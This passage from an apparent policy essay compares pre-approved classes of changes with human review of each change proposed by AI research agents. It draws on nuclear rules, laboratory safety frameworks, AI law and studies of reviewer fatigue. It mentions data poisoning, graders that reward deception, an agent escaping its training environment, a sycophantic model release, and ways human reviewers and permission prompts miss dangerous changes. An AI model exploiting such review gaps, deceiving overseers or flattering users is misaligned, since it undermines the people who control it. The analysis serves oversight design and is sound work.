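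As an exception, when a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider "pre-determined" and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A provider could therefore retrain a diagnostic system periodically within limits it had already assessed, but it would need a new assessment to change the system from advising doctors to making decisions automatically. Whether an upgrade to a software library would need a new assessment depends on how it affects accuracy or security.

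The Act thus uses a documented plan for expected changes and a limit on consequences for the rest. The FDA reviews every plan, but Article 43 of the Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the party proposing the changes also defines which ones are permitted.

Ferrario and Hatherley also point out that a permitted change can still matter to users. A doctor who has learned when to trust a system may not know that an update has altered its answers. They recommend informing users when a permitted change passes a threshold of importance. An envelope can therefore have a middle band of changes that require notice but not approval.

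### The nuclear criteria in AI terms

The laboratory with 200 proposed changes a week can adapt 50.59 by replacing the safety analysis report with a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would describe the harmful events the laboratory has considered, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or an agent copying confidential files. It would also describe the safeguards against them, such as filters, monitors, access controls and logs.

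Each of the eight criteria then becomes a boundary test. A "yes" to any of them sends the change to a person.

| 50.59 criterion | Question about a proposed AI change |
|---|---|
| (i) Accident frequency | Would it cause more than a minimal increase in how often a harmful event in the safety case occurs? |
| (ii) Equipment malfunction | Would it make a safeguard more than minimally likelier to fail? |
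| (iii) Accident consequences | Would it make a harmful event more than minimally worse, for example by giving an agent wider access? |
| (iv) Malfunction consequences | Would it make a safeguard's failure more than minimally worse, for example by removing the backup? |
| (v) New type of accident | Would it make possible a type of harmful event that the safety case does not cover? |
| (vi) New malfunction result | Would it let a safeguard fail with a result that the safety case does not cover? |
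| (vii) Barrier limits | Would it exceed or alter a fixed limit, such as the highest acceptable score on a test of dangerous abilities? |
| (viii) Evaluation method | Would it change the tests, scoring or assumptions behind the safety case? |

A rule that permits "minimal" increases has to set a numerical limit, and small increases take large samples to measure. Suppose that a model complies with 1% of the harmful requests in a test and that the laboratory's limit is 3%. If the laboratory applied the NRC's guideline for radiation doses, a change could use up to 10% of the remaining margin, or 0.2 percentage points. Testing the old and new models on separate random samples of 1,000 requests each would give the difference between their rates a standard error of about 0.5 points. The laboratory would need about 22,000 requests per model to reduce the standard error to 0.1 points, which is half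 the 0.2-point increase it is trying to detect.

### The six changes under these criteria

The learning-rate change is easy to allow. The experiment is small, nobody will use the resulting model, and none of the safeguards changes.

The edit to the laboratory's tests would clearly go to review, because criterion (viii) covers it directly. A laboratory could exempt small corrections by copying the nuclear rule's exception for methods that give essentially the same results. To check that the results match, it would keep the old tests and rescore several past models with both versions.

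Removing the logging step is also easy to classify if the safety case lists the log as something inspectors rely on, because the change then weakens a safeguard and fails criterion (ii). If the safety case omits the log, a classifier could conclude that the change affects nothing important. The classification therefore depends on how completely the laboratory has described its safeguards.

The data mix is harder because nobody can calculate how new proportions of familiar sources will affect the rate of harmful behavior. The laboratory can allow the training run in advance and make any use of the resulting model conditional on the test results.

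Copying the rule's present wording could let through changes with unknown flaws, because that wording requires some reason to believe that an increase in risk is real. For example, a classifier might allow the new grader for reinforcement learning because it has no specific reason to think the grader rewards deception, even though nobody would know about such a flaw beforehand.

The pretraining run with four times the compute is the hardest to judge by criterion (v), because the laboratory cannot list the new model's abilities before training it. A simple cap on compute would send the run straight to a person for approval.

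### The missing catalogue of accidents

The main objection to this translation is that the nuclear criteria require comparing a change with a catalogue of analyzed accidents, and AI has no comparable catalogue. Reactor engineers can work through the ways a plant might lose cooling or gain too much power because they understand its parts and can calculate how they behave. Their catalogue leaves out some severe accidents, but they can still use it to judge whether a new valve creates a new type of accident.

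An AI developer's list of harmful events comes largely from experience with earlier models and guesses about the next one. If a change produces an event that isn't on the list, the change may have made the event possible, or the event may have been possible all along and nobody had thought of it. Criterion (v) cannot distinguish these cases, and before a change, the developer often doesn't know whether the criterion is met.

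Counting "don't know" as either "no" or "yes" causes problems. If it counts as "no", the new grader and the larger pretraining run can both go ahead without individual approval. If it counts as "yes", almost every training run needs individual approval, and the laboratory must again review nearly everything. The NRC relaxed its wording for plants that already had detailed accident analyses, and a laboratory without such analyses has much less justification for doing the same.

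The best reply is to stop asking the classifier to recognize new types of accident. The laboratory can define the class narrowly by what it has already tested and treat everything else as outside. A draft envelope might permit a change only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It belongs to a short list, such as adjusting an experiment's settings or the proportions of data sources already in use.
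2. Its settings, taken together, lie within a region where the laboratory has already trained and tested models of the same kind.
3. It leaves the graders, tests, logs, safeguards and access permissions as they are.
4. Nobody uses the resulting model outside the experiment until it passes a fixed set of tests on data that the proposer has not seen.
5. The tests reveal no unexpected ability or behavior. If they do, the model waits for a person's decision.

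The learning-rate change qualifies if the laboratory has tried similar rates before. The data mix qualifies if its proportions fall within the tested region and the model passes its tests. The new grader, the edited tests and the missing log fail condition 3, and the pretraining run fails condition 2. Classifying these six changes doesn't require anyone to predict an accident. Condition 5 also covers the retrained hospital alarm, whether or not anyone wants to advertise its new ability, but only if the tests are broad enough to reveal that ability.

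Some harmless changes will fall outside the envelope and still be reviewed. Suppose that the envelope covers 150 of the 190 changes a week that need no individual review. People would then examine the ten important changes and 40 others, instead of all 200. The 40 extra reviews are acceptable because an unnecessary review does less damage than an unreviewed change to a grader.

A narrow class does not fully solve the problem, because two changes can match in everything the laboratory records and still differ in something it does not. For example, a new batch from a familiar data source may contain documents planted to corrupt the model. The data proportions would still be within the tested region, and the model might pass every test that does not involve those documents. The laboratory can reduce this risk by approving specific versions of a dataset instead of a named source, but each new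 version would then need its own decision.

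## Which AI training runs and updates need approval today

Neither US nor EU law requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before it trains or updates a general-purpose AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT. Companies decide for themselves, under policies they wrote and can change, and the law mostly requires them to report or publish what they have done. If a change falls outside the limits approved in advance, an AI developer usually has to write a document and satisfy its own executives, while a reactor operator has to wait for the NRC.

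### What makes a company reassess a model

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Under that version, Anthropic repeated its tests every three months, and the tests were supposed to leave a buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that one round of tests finished three days late and that the company could not confidently predict such a buffer. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

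The current version relies more on judgment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models. According to a third-party summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic also publishes a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. Anthropic refined its rules for these off-cycle updates in May 2026. In effect this is a standing pre-authorization, because a model that is only slightly more capable can go ahead on the reasoning of the last report. Anthropic itself proposes the model, decides whether it is significantly more capable, and approves it.

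A model used only by staff counts if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how the company reviews models before deploying them internally, so it makes a decision before internal use as well as before public release.

Classifying models has become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That test is easier to apply, since comparing two models takes less judgment than deciding whether one has crossed an absolute threshold.

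Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewer, but neither power lets it stop a training run.

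The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires an assessment of every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and of agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. A change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, requires a new assessment if the earlier one no longer reasonably applies. An incremental update needs a new assessment only if its abilities jump unexpectedly. An internal group of safety advisers makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

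Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The revision extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Internal use matters here because a model can propose and train its successors for months before any customer sees it.

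### What the law requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. The developer does not have to wait for a reply to continue training.

Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A signatory carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market, and it sends a report to the Commission's AI Office. If a later change, such as further training or added tools, undermines the signatory's reasons for calling the risks acceptable, it must update the assessment before it releases the change.

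The Code also has a rule for models that resemble earlier ones, and it is the nearest thing in AI law to the nuclear screening process. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one particular risk, if three things are true:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities, apart from negligible differences.
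- No known difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards would be expected to raise the risk.

The reference model must normally have been through the full process or on the market before the Code appeared. If the new model qualifies, its developer does not need independent evaluators for that risk. The developer does the scope classification, as a nuclear plant's engineers do, but with quick tests instead of an engineering analysis. If those tests don't measure a new ability, the developer could therefore skip the outside evaluation most likely to find it.

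Another rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Very few fine-tunes come near that. The Commission chose a test that is easy to apply, but it misses small modifications with large effects, such as a fine-tune that removes a model's refusals. A model that its original developer continues to train counts as the same model under the guidelines, so the one-third test does not apply.

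Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. A developer can proceed unless the office intervenes.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when or before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they decide that a modification is substantial, so each of these companies decides which of its updates require a new report. They must also send California's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the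 company.

New York came closer to a prohibition. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul that December largely followed California's disclosure rules instead. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's Amodei, describes published safety frameworks and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) as existing requirements in both states. It classes both laws, and a 2026 Illinois law, as transparency legislation. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission.

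### A license for each training run

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the strictest of the proposals. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft to cover every model whose planned training compute exceeds a high threshold. Before training, the developer would need a Training Authorization from a regulator. The application would describe the model, the timetable, the expected growth in abilities, and the safety and security measures. Training would be monitored, and while it was under way the developer and regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before issuing a card stating how the model may be deployed.

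This is case-by-case approval above the threshold and blanket permission below it. It would be workable in one respect, since only a few companies can afford runs of that size. But *Certified Safe* lists several problems that aviation doesn't have, or has in a much milder form. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would show a model is ready for use, or reliable experiments to test each one. A company could evade the last step by using the model internally without authorization. Compute may also be a poor filter, catching safe models along with dangerous ones.

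The comparison with the FAA makes the scheme look somewhat better than it is. American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but the FAA certifies machines whose failures engineers have studied for a century. The forecast of new abilities would be the weakest part of the application, for the same reason that criterion (v) of the nuclear rule is hard to apply to a large pretraining run.

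### From blocking releases to blocking training

Anthropic (2026) published a less demanding plan in June, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer would publish a new system card if a model for general access was materially more capable, in any of four risk areas, than anything the company had deployed before. The areas are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The developer would also publish a new card if it released a model of comparable ability under materially weaker safeguards, which is a good test because a company can make a product more dangerous without training anything.

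A release would go ahead unless someone objected. An agency could fine the developer or prohibit further deployments, but only if it found one of four faults. Three concern missing documents or an inadequate outside evaluation. The fourth is that the developer or its evaluator has found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards. In one optional version, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

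By November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted government oversight to begin earlier in development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause but proposes legislation based on five principles. According to the passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the legislation would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

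The part most relevant to changes proposed by AI systems is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could help improve later frontier models. Amodei wants to avoid a future in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

Unlike the other boundary tests in this area, the waiting period restricts which model can propose changes but not which changes it can propose. The older system can still propose a new grader or a larger training run on the first day. At 200 proposals a week, it would make about 1,700 to 2,600 before the new model could take over. When the period ends, the new model can start work without approval, unless the agency has extended the wait or blocked the model. The value of the delay therefore depends on what evaluators do during it. *Certified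 Safe* notes that the US drug law of 1938 gave regulators only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress lengthened this to 180 days in 1962.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. Parekh (2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The model may still be used for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the measure an experiment. Someone still has to decide which research counts as safety work. The work of the automated alignment researchers described earlier probably would, but a better method for training a model out of a fault might also be better for teaching it a skill.

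Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has separately paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic can end both this pause and the 14-day wait when it chooses.

### Limits that laboratories would agree on

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

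OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. It suits pretraining, which optimizes prediction directly, but is less suited to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its text prediction. A laboratory could stay within a perplexity limit and still make large gains with a new grader.

As Constantin points out, the proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is harsh for a first proposal, but it does not yet define an envelope because it gives no number and names no approver.

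### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself, often to keep out competitors. Noah (2026) shares this worry in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanting rules for AI but not wanting Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of regulatory capture before for supporting regulation.

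Some details of the plans count against the charge. The June thresholds exempt small companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. But a rival that outgrew the exemption would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to catch up.

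The charge is stronger when applied to the wording. The rules' coverage depends on the phrases "materially more capable" and "significantly greater capabilities", and developers know far more than any agency about how to measure either. If they also supply the definitions, they will in practice set the limits on what they can do without approval. Anthropic's framework addresses a related danger, that companies will seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests assigning highly rated ones at random.

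*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked in September why companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, as Anthropic's 14 days show, but slowing down alone puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment, and says this came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days by itself could lose most of its lead.

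Other critics find the plans too weak. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, while Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that improved its models in small steps might rarely have to wait.

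Lifland supports giving the government power to block training but expects its decisions to be disputed, because the science of risk assessment is immature. The group would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. Compliance with a cap is easier to check than a claim about safety, but a cap also restricts harmless experiments. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standard of responsible practice "woefully inadequate".

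### Which of the 200 changes would leave the laboratory

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example is large enough to fall under all these rules, and its last pretraining run used 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The new run, with four times the compute, would use 1.2 × 10²⁶. The laboratory would have to notify the European Commission, and the model would cross California's threshold, so its release would require a published report. Neither the Commission nor California would have to approve the run. Under *Certified Safe*, the laboratory would have to wait for authorization if the run passed the threshold. Under Amodei's plan, the run would need a risk assessment and the government could block it. Under OpenAI's proposal, the laboratory would have to demonstrate its safeguards if the model was going to cross an agreed limit.

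Under current law, the laboratory would not have to report the learning-rate change or the new data mix to any outside body. It would have to report the new grader only if it released the resulting model and judged that model substantially modified, and then only as part of a report on the whole model. Editing the tests could require a public notice in California, where a large developer must publish material changes to its safety framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days. But an edit to a few test questions would probably not count as material.

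Removing the logging step would go unreported unless the published framework promised to keep the log. In that case the removal could break California law, but a regulator would still have to find out about it. Under Amodei's plan, an evaluator working inside the laboratory would be best placed to notice. The evaluator could look at any of the 200 changes, but the changes would not need the evaluator's approval.

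## Approving each change: what review catches and what it costs

Under case-by-case approval, a reviewer can block any change, which gives them more power than an evaluator who can only look at changes. The argument for giving someone this power over every change rests on four claims. The reviewer sees the change itself and not just its category, can notice a problem that no rule anticipated, can refuse the change, and is answerable for the decision. Because a named person is answerable, that person has a reason to be careful, and others can later ask them why the change went ahead.

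All four claims are plausible for a manager who receives three proposals a week from colleagues, but they are harder to defend for one who receives 200 a week from software.

### 120 hours for 200 changes

Suppose the laboratory employs three reviewers who each spend 40 hours a week solely on reviewing changes. Their combined 120 hours allow 36 minutes for each of 200 changes. In that time, a reviewer has to open the files, work out what the change is for, read the test results and write down a decision. Thirty-six minutes is more than a learning-rate change needs but far too little for a new grader.

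If the laboratory approves the routine changes in advance, the reviewers can concentrate on the ten that deserve review and a random 10% of the other 190. They would then have 29 changes to review and a little over four hours for each, almost seven times as long as if they reviewed all 200.

This comparison assumes that the laboratory has correctly identified the ten. If it mistakes one of them for a routine change, that change has only a one-in-ten chance of being sampled, and by then the laboratory has already made it. The narrower envelope described earlier, which sends 40 harmless changes to review along with the ten, makes such mistakes less likely. With a 10% sample of the remaining 150, the reviewers would have about an hour and 50 minutes for each of 65 changes.

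Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the extra time helps. Suppose a reviewer finds a serious flaw 30% of the time in 36 minutes and 80% of the time in four hours. Counting flaws found afterwards in the sample, selective review finds more of the flaws if the laboratory recognizes at least four of the ten as needing review. If reviewers can find 60% of flaws in 36 minutes, the laboratory has to recognize at least eight. These rates are invented, but a laboratory could estimate its own by giving reviewers changes with known flaws.

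Higher volumes make individual approval much harder. Reviewing the 1,601 methods in the study of automated alignment researchers at 36 minutes each would have taken three reviewers eight weeks. Each review would have taken longer than training the method. The agents also worked around the clock, so a method one wrote on a Friday evening would have waited until Monday for review.

### What the reviewer sees

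A reviewer can rarely read a whole training change. If a fine-tune uses 50,000 examples and a reviewer reads one every five seconds, they can read 432 in 36 minutes, which is less than 1%, and about 6% in four hours. Reading the trained weights doesn't help, because nobody can tell from them how the model will behave. The reviewer therefore relies on a description of the data, a summary of the change's purpose and a set of test results, and the proposer has often produced all three.

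Users of AI agents have the same problem with much smaller decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and classifies 31 of them as uninformative approvals. In these cases, the prompt showed the user a command but not what the command would do to the files. One example is a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

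Expert reviewers also depend on what the proposer supplies. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A reviewer can therefore use the proposer's own evidence to reject an argument, but will find it much harder to discover evidence that the proposer never collected.

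A laboratory can reduce this dependence by letting reviewers draw their own sample of the training data and run their own tests. Both take time, which reviewers can find more easily for 29 changes than for 200.

### Noticing what no rule anticipated

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is good evidence that people can notice what tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version that was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Evaluations and user trials before the release had been positive, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, so an envelope built from those evaluations would have allowed the update. According to OpenAI, however, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

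The testers were examining one important release, but a reviewer with 200 changes a week is looking for something rare, and even experts are bad at that. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

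The clinic and the laboratory session differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or more. When targets are rare, people see them about as well but demand more evidence before reporting one. Feedback on each decision can make this worse, because people who see a long run of cases confirmed harmless learn to expect another.

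Besides giving reviewers more time, sorting changes before review should therefore help by making flawed changes a larger share of what they examine. If two of the 200 changes are seriously flawed and both are among the ten, that share is 1% under individual approval and about 7% under selective review. Even at 7%, flawed changes are rare enough for people to miss many of them.

Adding a second reviewer may not reduce the number of flaws missed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one research team tried seven remedies for missed targets, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one remedy improved detection. The team inserted short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, though this also produced more false alarms. A laboratory could copy this method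 by occasionally giving reviewers a batch with many deliberately flawed changes and then showing them what they missed.

### Repeated approvals

Repetition weakens attention even when danger is common. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, asked 102 students to download and rate phone apps every weekday for three weeks, and to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, and about a third of the warnings listed a risky permission. The share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Nothing bad happened to students who ignored a warning, so some may have concluded that the warnings signaled no real danger.

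Medical records suggest that irrelevant requests impair review more than hard work does. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians whose software reminded them about vaccines, tests and other recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. Acceptance did not depend on how many patients a clinician saw, and it did not decline over time for newly introduced reminders. The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. If the pattern holds for changes proposed by AI systems, removing pointless requests would help more than reducing reviewers' overall workload.

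Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct test of such review with AI agents. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission to run its commands. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

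Fatigue explains only a small part of that failure, since even fresh testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands. Most testers probably never read the prompts closely. They also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual prompts with its classifier. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

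Individual approval blocked more overreach in a shorter trial. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, about 20 percentage points more than people who first set standing rules for four categories, such as spending money.

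This result is weak evidence against standing permission, because 114 of the 140 rules that people wrote said "ask me". Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the standing-rules group, people approved 133 when asked, and rules allowed only 15. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to that group, which weakens the comparison. A laboratory whose envelope sends most changes back to a person would have the same problem, because its rules would decide very little.

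### Refusing, and answering for the decision

The GPT-4o testers noticed a problem, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users who tried it had responded well. The company later withdrew the update and called its decision to release it "the wrong call". A vague sense that something is wrong is hard to defend against good test scores, especially when the reviewer's employer wants the release. The power to refuse a change is more useful if reviewers can hold the change for further study without first proving it harmful.

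People do refuse substantial proposals. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger. Still, a proposed training run is more like a plan than a single command, so the experiments on permission prompts may understate how well individual approval of changes works.

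Refusals also create work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, notes that agents are designed to try another approach after a denial. A refused change may therefore come back in a different form and need another review.

Accountability seems to help less than one might expect. In the mammogram study, radiologists missed more cancers when they believed they were responsible for real patients than when they knew they were in an experiment. Responsibility also has to match what a person could have known. A reviewer who approved a dataset after reading 1% of it can explain the decision afterwards, but mostly by saying there was no time to read the rest.

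### OpenAI's Auto-review

Frequent requests for approval can leave people with less control than fewer requests would. In its default mode, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands there. It has to ask the user before doing anything else, and the requests are often mundane, such as to fetch a web page. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users, frustrated by these requests, switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions. Others wrote very broad exceptions, and a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python". Others approved commands they did not fully understand.

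Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area that acts as a standing permission. Whoever sets it up decides in advance which files and connections the agent can use, and the computer enforces those limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, keeps the sandbox but has a separate agent, rather than the user, review each request to go outside it. The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do.

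OpenAI illustrates the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own staff's use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and denied | 7 |

Codex continued by a safer route after four of the seven denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, the user would have received 720 requests instead of three.

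Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions depend on the task, the environment and how the sandbox is set up. The snapshot also does not measure whether the decisions were right, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the 713 approvals a careful person would have refused, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did harm.

Nor do the figures show that 93% of a laboratory's training changes could go ahead without review, because they count agent actions rather than training changes. A sandbox also limits what an action can reach while it runs, but a training job that never leaves its sandbox can still produce a model that behaves badly after release.

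### Delay as a benefit

Defenders of individual approval can reply that its slowness is useful. Three reviewers who spend 36 minutes on each change can approve no more than 200 a week, however many the agents propose. The effects of one change then have time to appear before many others build on it, and people have a better chance of understanding the system they are responsible for. As agents take over more of the research, approval may become one of the few steps that still happens at human speed. Amodei's proposed waiting period also assumes that delay is useful.

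The reply is persuasive about pace, but an approval queue is a crude way to control it because it delays repairs as well as risky changes. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that nearly all of the 69 studies it reviewed reported better prescribing. But in one, an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering two drugs together caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed immediate treatment. In a laboratory, the repair of a broken safety filter could wait behind a dozen learning-rate experiments. To prevent that, the laboratory would need a rule about which changes to review first, so it would have to classify them after all.

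A queue also limits the number of changes but not their size. A team that has to wait for every approval has a reason to combine ten small changes into one large one, which is harder to review. The delay lasts only as long as reviewers resist pressure to hurry. If proposals rose to 1,000 a week, the laboratory would have to let the backlog grow by 800 a week or cut each review to about seven minutes. Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted to skipping review altogether when short of time.

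A laboratory that wants a slower pace can set one directly by capping the number of changes per week or requiring an interval between a change and the next one that builds on it, with an exception for urgent repairs. Either limit is compatible with standing pre-authorization. A cap would also be more stable than a review queue, because hiring three more reviewers would double the pace the queue allows without changing the cap.

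## Where human judgment moves when a class is approved in advance

Instead of approving each change individually, people using standing pre-authorization decide what the class contains before an AI system proposes a change, and they check what happened after the change is in use.

### One data mix under both arrangements

Suppose the laboratory's research agent proposes that customer-service dialogues make up 30% of the data in a scheduled fine-tune, up from 20% last time.

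Under case-by-case approval, the proposal waits in a queue for a reviewer. The reviewer reads some of the dialogues and the agent's reasons, then allows the increase, refuses it or asks for a smaller one. The reviewer can use anything they know, for instance that customers complained last week about a model that apologizes too much.

Under standing pre-authorization, people made the main decision in January. A group of researchers studied past runs and permitted any share of dialogues up to 35%, at learning rates the laboratory had already tried with those shares. They also required each new model to pass a fixed set of tests before anyone uses it. On Tuesday a program checks the proposal against these conditions, and the run starts within minutes. If the agent had asked for 40%, the proposal would have gone to a person.

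The second arrangement has six points at which a person may have to decide something:

| Decision point | What the person decides | What the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the boundary (January) | Which changes the class contains, and which tests they must pass | Results of earlier changes, but nothing about this one |
| Classifying (Tuesday) | Whether the change meets the conditions, if a program cannot tell | The proposal and the conditions |
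| Handling exceptions (when they arise) | Whether to allow a change that falls outside | The whole proposal |
| Reading reports (monthly) | Whether the pattern of changes looks wrong | Counts, totals and test scores |
| Sampling (monthly) | Whether a randomly chosen change belonged in the class and worked as expected | The full record, including the results |
| Renewing or revoking (April) | Whether the class continues, shrinks or ends | What the reports and samples have revealed |

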